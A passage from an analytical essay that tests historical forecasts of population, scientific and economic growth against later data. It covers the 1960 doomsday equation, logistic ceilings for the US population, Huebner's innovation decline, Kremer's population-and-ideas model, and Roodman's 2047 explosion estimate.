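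MacEachern also found a letter that a woman in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, sent in November 1960. She wrote that overpopulation would soon take care of itself if women could have only the children they wanted, and described pregnancies that women around her had not chosen. Von Foerster replied that he agreed wholeheartedly. Her account of what would slow population growth has held up better than the equation or the proposal for a central control mechanism. Governments did intervene, most forcefully in China, but births also fell in countries that set no target.

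As the date approached in 2026, commentators returned to the question of what the 1960 paper was meant to do. The economist Javier Birchenall published "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark" in *Science*. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, the complex-systems researcher Luis Rocha (2026) credits Birchenall with recovering the 1960 paper's modelling innovation, early successes and final failure, but thinks he overlooked its humour. Rocha, who knew von Foerster and discussed the paper with him, says it aimed to show that a fixed formula is hopeless for a system that can adapt, and to urge people to act before the planet's limits forced change on them.

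Rocha's testimony is first-hand, and the peoplo-stat passage supports his account of the second aim. The first aim, showing that formulas fail for adaptive systems, is harder to find in the paper. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot praised the formula for staying accurate through two millennia of social change, which undercuts that argument unless the praise was insincere.

In Gibbs's article, Cohen objects that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". The equation does leave this out, although the paper discusses smaller families as the result of a mechanism that would be "extraordinarily difficult" to set up. The BBC asked the mathematician Sarah Hart about the paper on the day before the predicted doomsday. Hart (2026), in *News just in*, explained that people can think, unlike bacteria in a dish, so von Foerster and his colleagues expected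 them to escape the limits that stop bacteria.

### A new fit with a peak in 2030

Yakovenko repeated the exercise with estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and concluded that von Foerster had been right about the curve for only part of the period. He found separate stages:

1. From 10,000 to 3000 BCE, growth was roughly exponential, with the population multiplying by 2.7 every 2,800 years.
2. From 3000 BCE to about 1700, growth was somewhat faster than exponential, on a path that would have reached infinity in 3130.
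3. From about 1700 to 2000, growth was hyperbolic, with a singularity in 2030.
4. Since 2000, the population has fallen below the hyperbola.

Around 1693, the yearly increase in population roughly quadrupled. If the second stage had continued, about 0.8 billion people would be alive today. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

He also offers a mechanism, in which F stands for everything that helps people survive and multiply, such as knowledge and infrastructure. The population N grows at a rate proportional to F, and F grows at a rate proportional to N. Together, these equations imply that a weighted difference between F and N stays constant, so the growth rate equals a fixed term plus a term proportional to N. This yields the hyperbola without assuming it. The argument resembles the coalition argument with the game theory removed.

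For the years after 1700 he identifies F with carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Between 1700 and 2000 its concentration rose linearly with population, by about 18 parts per million for each additional billion people. This is what one would expect when more people burn more fuel, but it cannot show that fuel made the population grow hyperbolically. Medicine, sanitation and crop yields also improved in those centuries.

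His singularity in 2030 is only three years after the date predicted in 1960, and he presents it as essentially confirming the hyperbolic pattern, but the two results agree less closely than the dates suggest. His constant, the counterpart of K, is 2.63 × 10¹¹, nearly 50% larger than the 1960 value, so the two curves give different populations for the same year. He also rejects the claim the 1960 paper emphasized most, that a single curve covers two thousand years, and he uses seven adjustable constants where the paper used three.

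Zaccone and Trachenko (2025) use a more flexible equation from the physics of disordered materials, which includes exponential growth, logistic growth and the doomsday formula as special cases. They show that it can describe population growth over all 12,000 years. Because the equation can follow any of these curves, its fit to past data is weak evidence of which one comes next.

To describe the slowdown since 2000, Yakovenko replaces the time remaining, t₀ − t, with the square root of (t₀ − t)² + τ², a substitution physicists use to keep a quantity from becoming infinite. The added term hardly matters far from t₀, but near t₀ it makes the curve level off and turn downward. With τ equal to 32 years, he predicts that the population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 and fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. He suggests that the curve rounds off because the characteristic time of growth cannot shrink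 much below a human lifetime.

With this rounding, the population must peak in the year in which the hyperbola would have become infinite, and its fall must mirror its rise. Yakovenko reports that singularity dates of 2040 or 2050 fit the data up to 2000 fairly well but cannot match the later data with this formula. The choice of 2030 therefore depends on the formula, and other ways of rounding the curve would lead to other dates. The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza rounded off the yearly increase instead of the total, so that the population levels off and never declines. He put the greatest yearly increase at 2007 and later moved it to 2000, after it had already passed. Yakovenko rejects that version because the hyperbola points to 2030 and the yearly increase peaked decades earlier.

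The United Nations, in the medium scenario of its 2024 revision, expects world population to peak in the mid-2080s at about 10.3 billion. Its demographers project births and deaths by age and country rather than extending a curve for the total. Around 130 million people are born each year and around 60 million die, so for growth to stop by 2030, births would have to halve in about four years or deaths would have to double.

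Yakovenko's fit matched three centuries of data up to 2023, and he predicted that the population would peak at 8.23 billion in 2030. By TechSpot's figure, there were already about 8.3 billion people in October 2026. He warned that he had fitted World Bank data, which run slightly below the UN's, but the difference is a few tens of millions, too small to close the gap.

Yakovenko argues that a delay of a decade or two would be "minuscule on the scale of human history", and that the UN has been moving its own peak closer to the present. He may be right about the direction, and his date of 2030 is roughly compatible with the UN's low scenario of 2022. But the medium scenario puts the peak about 55 years later. Under that scenario, most of the children who would live through the decline he predicts would spend their whole working lives in a growing population.

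## Forecasts that growth would level off

Yakovenko's peak in 2030 follows many earlier forecasts that growth was about to stop, many of which use the logistic curve. The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst proposed the curve for population in 1838 and named it in 1845. He started from growth at a constant percentage rate and subtracted a term for the difficulty of finding good land. He conceded that one could make infinitely many hypotheses about how the growth rate falls (translated in Shulman 1997, *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation*), and he chose the simplest, that it falls in proportion to the rise in population.

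The logistic curve has its inflection point, where growth is fastest, at exactly half the ceiling, so anyone who thinks growth has peaked can find the ceiling by doubling the population at that point. The Gompertz curve, another S-curve that demographers and biologists use, has its inflection point at about 37 percent of the ceiling. If a population grew fastest at 100 million, the logistic ceiling would be 200 million and the Gompertz ceiling 272 million.

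### A ceiling of 197 million Americans

Verhulst's work was forgotten for some eighty years. In 1920 Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed of Johns Hopkins University independently derived the same equation while looking for a formula for the population of the United States. They assumed that the yearly increase is proportional both to the current population and to the country's unused capacity to support more people. They admitted that fitting a curve to past counts cannot demonstrate the law behind them. But they expected a true law of population growth to give a rough idea of the population even a thousand years ahead, barring a cataclysm.

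Pearl and Reed used the thirteen census counts from 1790 to 1910. The curve, as Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940), in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, restated it, is

N = 197.27 / (1 + 67.32e^(−0.0313t)),

with N in millions and t in years since 1780. The ceiling is 197 million, and the inflection point falls in 1914, four years after the last count. The curve passes exactly through the counts for 1790, 1850 and 1910, since three points are enough to fix three constants, and it misses the other ten by 3.3 percent at most.

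The table compares the curve with later censuses, in millions. It also includes the curve that Pearl, Reed and Joseph Kish refitted in 1940, and two cruder forecasts that continue the growth of 1900 to 1910, one at the same percentage rate and one with the same number of people added each decade. The counts from 1950 on include Alaska and Hawaii, which account for about a million people in 1970.

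| Year | Census | Logistic of 1920 | Logistic of 1940 | Same percentage rate | Same yearly increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 105.7 | 107.4 | – | 111.3 | 107.9 |
| 1930 | 122.8 | 122.4 | – | 134.7 | 123.9 |
| 1940 | 131.7 | 136.3 | – | 163.0 | 139.9 |
| 1950 | 151.3 | 148.7 | 143.8 | 197.3 | 155.9 |
| 1960 | 179.3 | 159.2 | 153.0 | 238.8 | 171.9 |
| 1970 | 203.2 | 167.9 | 160.4 | 289.0 | 187.8 |
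| 2000 | 281.4 | 184.7 | 174.3 | 512.3 | 235.8 |
| 2020 | 331.4 | 190.3 | 178.8 | 750.3 | 267.7 |

For forty years the 1920 curve stayed within 4 percent of the census. It was more accurate than a projection of constant percentage growth, which was 30 percent too high by 1950. But it was 11 percent too low in 1960, and the population passed the curve's supposed ceiling in the late 1960s. By 2020 the country had about 140 million more people than the curve predicted.

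The curve's forty years of good predictions were weak evidence for the ceiling, because an S-curve is almost straight near its inflection point. The straight line in the last column did nearly as well up to 1950 and much better afterwards. Pearl and Reed had dismissed the straight-line method in 1920 as grossly inaccurate over any considerable period.

As with the doomsday equation, the logistic's totals could be close even when its growth rates were wrong. It predicted increases of 13.9 million in the 1930s and 12.4 million in the 1940s. The actual increases were about 9 million and 20 million, so the errors partly cancelled and the 1950 total came out close. The statistician Udny Yule had described a sharper test in a 1925 address, which Shulman also excerpts. In a simple logistic the percentage growth rate falls continuously from the start, so a steadily rising rate rules it out. The American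 rate rose from 7 percent in the 1930s to 15 percent in the 1940s and 18.5 percent in the 1950s.

The 1940 refit, which added the counts of 1920, 1930 and 1940, matched the whole record better than the original curve, with a typical error of 0.88 million against 1.37 million. But its ceiling fell to 184 million because the Depression had reduced births, so thirty more years of data made the forecast worse. The note reporting the refit appeared five days after Pearl died and ended with the hope of saying more about the two curves in 1950.

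In *Implications of Prospective United States Population Growth in the 1960s*, the Stanford economist Joseph Davis attributed a "wholly unexpected" population upsurge to earlier marriage and higher fertility. The share of American women aged 20 to 24 who had never married fell from 47 percent in 1940 to 28.5 percent in 1959. Davis found the Pearl and Reed curve's projections unbelievable because its most basic assumption no longer held.

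Pearl and colleagues held that a population would keep to its curve unless conditions, including economic and social ones, went through a "serious or cataclysmic" change, and they promised to calculate a new curve if that happened. This is a reasonable way to update a forecast, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a missed forecast can itself count as evidence that conditions changed. *U.S. Population Data*, a handout from Texas A&M University, fits a logistic curve to the censuses from 1790 to 2000 and gets a ceiling of 442.5 million. The estimated limit of the American population has been 197, 184 and 443 million, depending on when the data stop.

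Pearl's forecast for the world also failed. In the 1930s, according to Time's *Flattened Population*, he expected world population to level off at 2.6 billion some 160 years later. It passed that figure in the early 1950s, within about twenty years.

### Price and the saturation of science

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, made the same argument about science in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He estimated that the numbers of scientific journals, papers and scientists had doubled every 10 to 20 years, depending on how strictly he counted, for about three centuries, far outpacing population growth. He noted that another hundredfold increase would mean two scientists for every person and dog. He concluded that "scientific doomsday" was less than a century away and that growth must slow, following an S-curve. He suspected that science had already passed the curve's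 midpoint in the 1940s or 1950s.

A quantity that follows a logistic curve can at most double after the curve's midpoint. In *Growth rates of modern science* (2021), Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz combined four publication databases and found average long-run growth of 4.1 percent a year, a doubling time of 17.3 years. At that rate the yearly number of papers would have grown about fifteenfold between 1950 and 2018. UNESCO's 2021 science report found that the number of researchers rose by almost 14 percent between 2014 and 2018, three times as fast as the population. At that pace the number of researchers would double in about 22 years, a little longer than Price's range, so growth may have slowed but had not stopped.

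Price was right that scientists cannot outgrow the population forever. This limits how many there can be, but it is almost no help in predicting when growth will begin to slow. In 2018 about one person in 860 worldwide was a researcher, so there was still a great deal of room for growth. Much of the growth after 1963 came from countries that had few scientists when he wrote, above all China.

### Huebner's return to the Dark Ages

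Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at the US Naval Air Warfare Center in California, forecast a decline instead of a plateau. *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005) uses data from a reference book by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans that lists 8,583 events in the history of science and technology. Huebner took the 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages, which he put in the mid-fifteenth century, and divided the number in each year by the world population. This rate rises into the nineteenth century and falls through the twentieth.

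He fitted a bell curve, adjusted for population growth, to the yearly figures from 1453 to 2003. The curve peaks in 1873, at about 16 events a year per billion people. In 2024 it drops below three, which was the highest rate reached in the Dark Ages. He estimated the total stock of economically feasible technology by adding up the events under the whole curve, past and future. By this measure, the world had 85 percent of it in 2004 and would have 90 percent in 2018 and 95 percent in 2038. He said he was not trying to predict exactly when the rate would reach a given level.

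The comparison with the Dark Ages is between rates per person, so it sounds more dramatic than it is. With today's population, Huebner's formula gives about 23 events for 2024, as many as for 1873, whereas the Dark Ages rate of three per billion people meant about one event a year. *Entering a dark age of innovation* (Adler, 2005) reports him saying that he was not predicting a new dark age.

The formula gives between 33 and 41 events a year from 1950 to 2005, while the population grew about 2.6-fold. Because the yearly number of events was fairly steady, most of the fall in events per person comes from population growth. The compilers of a reference book would produce this pattern if they gave each recent decade about the same space, regardless of the actual rate of innovation.

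Huebner thought his method, if anything, overstated innovation in recent decades, because the book has 37 entries for space shuttle missions, most of which he regarded as repetition. He is probably right about the shuttle, but the example also shows how much the count depends on the compilers' judgement. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar objection in Adler's article, calling the list arbitrary and "no basis" for measuring innovation.

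John Smart, who ran a think tank on accelerating change, accepted Huebner's finding but explained it differently. He argued that people no longer noticed innovation because it was moving into computing, such as the computing used to design a car and run its supply chain. Huebner answered that if historians of technology do not notice a development, it is probably a minor one. That reply defines innovation by what historians notice. Smart's explanation also has a weakness, because he gave no way to measure the hidden innovation.

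The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis took a position between the two. In *Discussion of Huebner Article*, Modis (2005) read the result as a claim that the share of people who produce innovations is shrinking, not that technology is running out. In Adler's article, he agreed that exponential change could not last, but he expected a long, slow decline mirroring the rise, with as much change ahead as behind. This view follows from his logistic fit to a list of milestones.

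Huebner's second measure was the number of US patents granted each year to residents, per head of population, which peaked in 1916. His last data point, an average for the 1990s, had already turned upward. Smart looked up newer figures and found patents per head back at 95 percent of the early peak, according to a quotation from his review in *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation*, a forum thread started by stbalbach (2005). The rise continued, and in 2015 the US Patent Office counted about 141,000 patents for inventions by residents, or some 440 per million people, higher than any rate in Huebner's data. Patents are a poor measure over such long periods because the law changed a good deal, as the Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* notes. Still, they no longer provide the independent support for which Huebner cited them.

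The same article from the Adam Smith Institute, a British think tank, reports that his index correlates at 0.865 with figures in Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment*. The agreement supports the index because Murray compiled his figures for a different purpose. However, Murray's inventory ends in 1950, so it cannot confirm the steepest part of the decline.

Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, used language models to extract a newer and longer list from Wikipedia, with 54,079 innovations up to 1999. On this list, innovations per head rose steadily in the United States over the past century and stagnated in many European countries. Wikipedia has no page limit, and its editors probably cover recent devices more fully than old ones, so this list may err in the opposite direction. Because the two lists disagree about the United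 States, where most twentieth-century innovation took place, the 1873 peak looks like an artifact of the one book used to compile the earlier list.

Even a real decline in innovations per person would not imply a limit to technology. If the world produced 40 important innovations every year forever, the rate per person would fall whenever the population grew, but technology would still advance without end. Huebner found a limit because he fitted a bell curve, which has a finite area, so his formula would have given a limit for any data. Fitting a hyperbola produces a singularity in the same way. He also allowed that the limit might lie in the human brain and that artificial intelligence or genetic engineering could lift it, so his forecast of decline has an exception as broad as Pearl's.

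### Finding a ceiling from below

The logistic equation shows why these forecasters had so little to go on. Rearranged to give the ceiling M, it reads

M = N/(1 − g/a),

where N is the present size, g the current percentage growth rate and a the initial one. The ceiling therefore depends on how far growth has slowed, that is, on the ratio g/a. At 10 percent of the ceiling, growth still runs at 90 percent of its initial rate, and the forecaster has to detect the missing tenth.

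Growth rates are hard to measure that well because they are calculated from differences between counts. Suppose a population grew by 30 percent in a decade. If the first count is 2 percent too low and the second 2 percent too high, the growth appears to be 35 percent, an error larger than the slowdown.

The next table shows the ceilings a forecaster would calculate after misjudging g/a by 5 or 10 percentage points in either direction, for a process whose true ceiling is 100. The last column shows how closely a plain exponential can follow the true curve, starting from 1 percent of the ceiling.

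| Data reach | True g/a | Ceiling if g/a is off by 5 points | Ceiling if g/a is off by 10 points | Largest miss of the best exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of ceiling | 90% | 67 to 200 | 50 to infinity | 1% |
| 30% of ceiling | 70% | 86 to 120 | 75 to 150 | 6% |
| 50% of ceiling | 50% | 91 to 111 | 83 to 125 | 14% |

When the data reach only 10 percent of the ceiling, an exponential stays within about 1 percent of a curve that levels off, and ordinary errors would hide the difference completely. Estimates of the ceiling become useful only near the halfway point, when growth is about to slow anyway.

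*s curves theodore modis* (2024), which reproduces passages from one of Modis's books, describes a simulation in which he and his colleague Alain Debecker generated data along S-curves, added random errors and tried to recover the original curves in more than 40,000 fits. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover about half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10 percent, the estimated ceiling will be within 20 percent of the true one nine times out of ten.

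Pearl and Reed met those conditions. Their data reached 47 percent of the ceiling they estimated, and census errors are far smaller than 10 percent. Under the rule, the true ceiling should have been below about 237 million, but the 1990 census counted 250 million people. Modis and Debecker generated their data from curves with a fixed ceiling, so their rule accounts only for measurement error. The American ceiling, if there was one, rose when people began to marry earlier and have more children, and no analysis of the counts up to 1910 could have revealed that.

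### What the S-curve slogan leaves out

People often answer forecasts of rapid growth by saying that every exponential is really an S-curve. This is almost certainly true in the long run for anything that needs land, energy or people, so exponential growth in such things can't be treated as a permanent law. But the S-curve claim doesn't specify when growth will level off or how high, which a forecaster needs to know.

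A forecaster can go wrong by ignoring a ceiling or by setting it too low. Suppose a process growing along an S-curve stands at 10 and has a ceiling of 100. After three of its initial doubling times it will have reached 47. A forecaster who ignores the ceiling and extends the current growth rate will predict 65, which is too high by a factor of 1.4. One who believes that growth has just peaked, and therefore puts the ceiling at 20, will predict a little under 20, which is too low by a factor of 2.4. After six doubling times the two forecasts are wrong by about the same factor, and beyond that the exponential forecast is worse. The same trade-off applies to the S-curves that some analysts fit to measurements of AI.

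A population may keep growing after it reaches one ceiling, so a forecaster who correctly predicts that the present curve will flatten can still be wrong about the eventual total. Yule suggested that a population might pass from one logistic cycle to another, for instance when an agricultural country starts to develop industry.

For forecasting, knowing what limits growth helps more than knowing the shape of the curve. In 1960, Davis refused to forecast births. But nearly everyone who would be over ten in 1970 was already alive, so he predicted that this group would number within 2 to 5 percent of 167.5 million. The 1970 census counted about 166 million.

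## Hyperbolic models of population and economic output

Hyperbolic curves need a mechanism to explain them as much as curves that flatten do. The 1960 doomsday equation rested on a loose argument about coalitions. Economists have since given a better reason why a larger population or economy might grow faster, which is that any number of people can use the same idea. Copying a plough's design, unlike borrowing the plough, takes nothing away from its owner. Ten times as many people should come up with roughly ten times as many ideas, and everyone can use all of them.

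### Kremer's loop from people to ideas to people

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined this point with the theory of Thomas Malthus that population grows until it has eaten up any gain in the food supply. Johansen and Sornette restate the model in a few equations, with N for population, Y for output and A for the level of technology:

1. Y = (AN)^(1−α), where α lies between 0 and 1. The amount of land does not change, so twice as many people produce less than twice as much.
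2. Y/N = ȳ, the subsistence income. Whenever output per person rises above ȳ, more children survive, and the extra mouths push it back down.
3. dA/dt = bAN. Each person raises the level of technology by the same tiny percentage a year, b.

Putting the output equation into the income equation gives A^(1−α) = ȳN^α, so population grows (1−α)/α times as fast as technology. If α is one third, for example, every 1 percent improvement in technology feeds 2 percent more people. Since technology grows at the rate bN,

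growth rate of N = ((1−α)/α) × bN.

The growth rate is proportional to the population, which gives the hyperbola with k = 1. Kremer derived this relationship from assumptions about farming and invention, whereas in the 1960 paper it came mostly from fitting the data.

The prediction of infinity at a finite date still depends on the exact form of the assumptions. Kremer adapted a 1988 model by the demographer Ronald Lee, who tied growth rates to the logarithms of population and technology. In both models, more people have more ideas and ideas feed more people. But as the economist David Roodman notes in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), Lee's quantities can grow ever faster but never reach infinity at a finite date.

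Kremer tested the prediction on population estimates from one million BC to 1990. He regressed the average growth rate in each of 37 intervals on the population at the start of the interval. Growth was about 0.52 percentage points a year higher for each additional billion people, and population alone accounted for 92 percent of the variation. Unlike a log-log plot, this method does not require choosing a singularity date first. The slope corresponds to a K of about 190 billion, close to the 179 billion of the 1960 paper, and implies that population, starting from its 1960 level, would become infinite around 2023.

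The 92 percent comes mostly from the modern intervals. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) reprints Kremer's series. Population rose from 50 million to 170 million in the thousand years before AD 1, or 0.12 percent a year, and to 265 million in the next thousand, or 0.04 percent a year. Kremer's slope implies 0.03 percent for the earlier millennium and 0.09 percent for the later one, so growth should have tripled, but it fell by almost two thirds. Errors this small hardly affect the regression because modern growth rates are 1 or 2 percent.

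After 1990 the rule failed much as the doomsday equation did. For the 2025 population of 8.2 billion, it gives growth of 4.3 percent a year, but the actual rate was a little under 1 percent.

### Regions that the sea cut off

Kremer's other test compares separate regions instead of tracking world population over time. When the ice sheets melted at the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island between Tasmania and the Australian mainland. For roughly ten thousand years these populations exchanged almost no ideas. Larger regions held more people at the start, so if the theory is right they should have ended up with better technology and more people per square kilometre.

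By 1500 the Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas about 0.4 and Australia about 0.03. The people of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. Tasmania's rank is uncertain because estimates of its density run from 0.02 to 0.07, which could put it below or above Australia. The order of the three large regions would stay the same even if the estimates changed a lot. If the Americas had 50 million people instead of the 14 million Kremer used, their density would still have been less than a third of the Old World's.

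This is better evidence for the mechanism than any curve through world totals, because a curve through time can rise for many reasons. But it covers only five cases, and the regions differed in more than size. The Old World had most of the animals that people could domesticate, much of Australia is desert, and people reached the Americas late. The comparison also supports only the general claim that larger connected populations invent faster. It does not show that the growth rate is proportional to population, an assumption the singularity date depends on.

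Separate evidence supports the income equation. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, compared countries between the years 1 and 1500 and found that those with more productive land or an earlier start in farming had denser populations but not noticeably higher incomes.

### Johansen and Sornette's transition in 2052

Johansen and Sornette came to the subject from physics, where they had studied how materials crack before they break. They fitted accelerating curves to world population, to estimates of world output since the year 1, and to six stock indices, including a reconstructed Dow Jones average going back to 1790.

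In their first fits, they fixed the singularity date in advance. For population, moving the assumed date from 2030 to 2050 improved the fit to recent decades but worsened the fit to the early centuries. For share prices, moving it from 2040 to 2060 raised the exponent from 0.68 to 0.86 for the Dow and from 1.10 to 1.40 for the S&P 500. They judged all these dates compatible with the data.

For output and share prices, Johansen and Sornette fitted the power law to the logarithm of the series to reduce the effect of inflation. If the logarithm of output follows a hyperbola, output itself rises far faster than a hyperbola. They thought it remarkable that the fits for population and the economy gave about the same date. Because the two fits use different curves, the coincidence is weaker evidence for a common process than it looks.

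Johansen and Sornette added a wave to the power law to pin down the date of the singularity. The wave's peaks get closer together as that date approaches, with each gap about 2.7 times shorter than the one before. Adding the wave cut the typical error of the population fit by nearly three quarters. It also brought the number of adjustable constants to seven, for 19 data points. They argue that only three of the seven have physical meaning, but all seven help the curve pass close to the points.

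The margin in "2052 ± 10" comes from repeating this fit on slightly different versions of the data. Some versions left out the earliest points and changed little. Others stopped earlier:

| Population data end in | Fitted singularity |
|---|---|
| 1970 | 2034 |
| 1980 | 2043 |
| 1990 | 2043 |
| 1998 | 2056 |
| 1999 (October) | 2062 |

Almost thirty more years of data made the predicted date 28 years later. Johansen and Sornette set aside the 1970 result as an outlier and treated the spread of the others as their uncertainty. But the dates drift later, as they would if growth had stopped accelerating. In a hyperbolic model, the years remaining until the singularity equal k divided by the growth rate, so if the actual growth rate stays constant, the estimated time left also stays constant, and the predicted date moves a year later every year.

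The version with a singularity in 2056 gives more than 13 billion people for 2025, at least five billion too many.

They also forecast the Dow, which could be checked much sooner. They discarded most of their fits because the constants were implausible, leaving five with singularities in 2007, 2009, 2046, 2053 and 2067. The errors of the last three differ by less than 0.3 percent, so dates 21 years apart fit the data almost equally well. They preferred 2053, which had the smallest error and the most reasonable constants. From about 11,000 in early 2000, that curve reached between 36,000 and 40,000 in 2018 to 2020 and 100,000 in 2026. They warned readers to take extrapolations closer to the singularity with a "hand-full of salt". The warning was justified, because their constants put the Dow at about 80 billion in 2053.

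The Dow first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024, so the nearer forecast came true three or four years late. The index ended 2025 at about 48,000 and would have had to more than double in 2026 to match the later one. Projecting the Dow's average twentieth-century growth of about 5.3 percent a year forward from 2000 would have given 34,000 for the end of 2020 and 44,000 for the end of 2025. The actual figures were about 30,600 and 48,000. This steady-growth forecast was closer than the accelerating one both times, and the gap between the two widened as the accelerating curve steepened.

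### Errors that come in runs

The usual margin of error for a least-squares fit assumes that the data points' errors are independent, but in a long historical series they are correlated. The Black Death left Europe's population below its earlier path for generations, so the errors for 1400 and 1450 have the same cause. Twenty points with correlated errors contain much less information than twenty independent ones. The calculated margin is therefore too small, as with the 5.5 years given for the doomsday date predicted in 1960.

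Kremer's regression avoids the worst of this because it relates growth in each interval to the population at its start, instead of fitting one curve to all of history. Even so, its Durbin–Watson statistic was 1.10, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.45 between one error and the next. The statistic is close to 2 when successive errors are unrelated.

Roodman also found that this approach makes contradictory assumptions. The regression applies the same kind of error to every historical interval, though the intervals range from a decade to thousands of years. Suppose growth over each five-year period equals a rule plus a random error. A shock in the first period changes the size of the population, which under a hyperbolic rule changes growth in the second. Growth over the full ten years is then not the rule plus a simple error.

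He therefore let the shocks arrive continuously. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, an essay for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explains the method in plain language, and his technical paper gives the equation for world output Y:

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY)dt + σ√(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW.

The first term produces hyperbolic growth, with B in place of the 1/k of the earlier equations. The second allows for steady decay, as when people forget skills. In the third, dW is a step in a random walk, and σ sets the size of the shocks. A shock such as a plague or an invention changes the whole later path, because growth continues from the new level. Roodman chose the form of the third term partly because it makes the equation solvable, and he acknowledges that it may misjudge how random history has been.

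He checked the method on simulated histories with a known B of 0.552. Least-squares estimates had a standard deviation of 0.136, compared with 0.05 for his own. His method was bound to do well because he had generated the histories with his own model, but the size of the difference shows how imprecise the older approach could be. On real population data, his method gives a B of 0.56, while Kremer's more general regressions had given 1.03, and 1.22 when the data stopped in 1960. Much of the apparent agreement on an exponent of 1 therefore depends on how the analyst treats errors.

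### Roodman's median date of 2047

Roodman's main series has 36 estimates of world output. It begins with $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, which is 4 million people at $400 a year each in 1990 prices, and ends with $73.6 trillion in 2019. The fitted B is 0.55. Starting from the 2019 level, output reaches infinity by 2047 in half of the simulations, and the 95 percent range is 16 years either side.

He had hoped that randomness would make the infinity avoidable. In the fitted model, the chance that output never explodes is about one in 10⁶⁹. That number assumes the equation is correct, which is the main thing a sceptic would doubt.

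In simulations starting from 10,000 BC, some histories explode by 3000 BC, others have not exploded by AD 5000, and the median explosion date is AD 1527. If the model is right, the date of the explosion is very hard to predict until late in the process. That undermines the 1960 claim that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years.

The date also depends on which data Roodman used:

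| Data | Median date |
|---|---|
| Output since 10,000 BC, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 2047 |
| The same, with annual figures after 1950 | 2073 |
| Output since one million BC, one figure per decade after 1950 | 2041 |
| The same, with annual figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| Preferred series, stopped in 2000 | 2031 |
| World population since 10,000 BC | 2175 |

Lowering or raising the ancient output figures by as much as a factor of 2.7 moved the preferred date only to 2050 or 2043, while adding the years from 2000 to 2019 made it 16 years later. The forecast therefore depends far more on the recent record than on the poorly known distant past. Recent data also made Johansen and Sornette's date later.

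An advantage of Roodman's model is that its fit can be tested at each date. Given each observation, it produces a distribution for the next one, and if the model is right, the actual values should be scattered across those distributions with no pattern. Roodman refitted the model to the data before each date and found that output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, while the four values since 1990 were all low. A formal test rejects the assumption that the misses are independent (p = 0.007). The model's random shocks accounted for plagues and depressions but not for changes in growth that lasted decades.

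The next table shows the size of the recent shortfall. The middle column gives average growth on the model's median path, calculated from Roodman's constants and starting from actual output at the beginning of each period. The actual figures come from his series, except the last, which is based on International Monetary Fund estimates.

| Period | Model, percent a year | Actual, percent a year |
|---|---|---|
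| 1950–60 | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| 1960–70 | 2.1 | 5.0 |
| 1970–80 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| 1980–90 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 1990–2000 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| 2000–10 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| 2010–19 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| 2019–25 | 7.4 | about 3 |

The world economy grew much faster than the model predicted during the post-war boom and more slowly from the 1980s. By the 2010s it was growing at little more than half the predicted rate, and since 2019 at less than half. The constants were fitted to data up to 2019, so only the last row is an out-of-sample test, and it shows the largest error. Output rose about 19 percent between 2019 and 2025, compared with 53 percent on the median path. Even with the constants unchanged, the 2025 level of output moves the median date from 2047 to about 2051, and refitting them would probably move it further.

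Actual economic growth has stayed between 3 and 4 percent for half a century, which is fast by pre-1950 standards. The hyperbola fails because it requires the growth rate to keep rising, but the rate peaked in the 1960s.

### The missing births

Defenders of hyperbolic models attribute the slowdown to falling birth rates. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that this fall, together with the theory of people and ideas, can account for both ten thousand years of acceleration and the steady growth of the past 150 years in the richest countries. For most of history, extra output led to more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. Once families in richer countries chose to have fewer children, extra output no longer led to more people, and this feedback stopped. It could resume if AI systems, or something else that money can buy, were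 able to do the work of researchers.

The timing fits, because world population growth has slowed since the 1960s, but falling births alone cannot reconcile Kremer's model with the data. His ideas equation makes the growth rate of technology proportional to population, regardless of what determines population. World population has more than tripled since 1950, so technology should be improving more than three times as fast as it was then. But in Roodman's series, output per person grew 2.8 percent a year in the 1950s and 2.4 percent in the 2010s.

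The defence therefore needs a second assumption, that ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Roodman's multi-factor model combines the two assumptions, with research adding to technology at a rate proportional to A^φ × Y. If φ is zero, a given amount of spending always buys the same improvement, and if φ is negative, each advance makes the next one more expensive. He estimates from American data for 1930 to 2015 that φ is about −3, so ideas have become much harder to find.

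Whether output still explodes depends on which inputs it can increase. In Roodman's illustrative economy, labour, capital and skills each have a weight of 0.3 in production, and fixed natural resources have the remaining 0.1. If output increases every input except natural resources, so that a richer world also has more people, growth explodes for any φ above −9. Applying his stability condition to the same economy with a constant population raises the threshold to −1.5. The American estimate of −3 lies between these thresholds, so the economy explodes if higher output leads to more people and otherwise settles down. Machines that could replace every kind of worker, including researchers, would move the threshold back toward −9, because output could increase their number.

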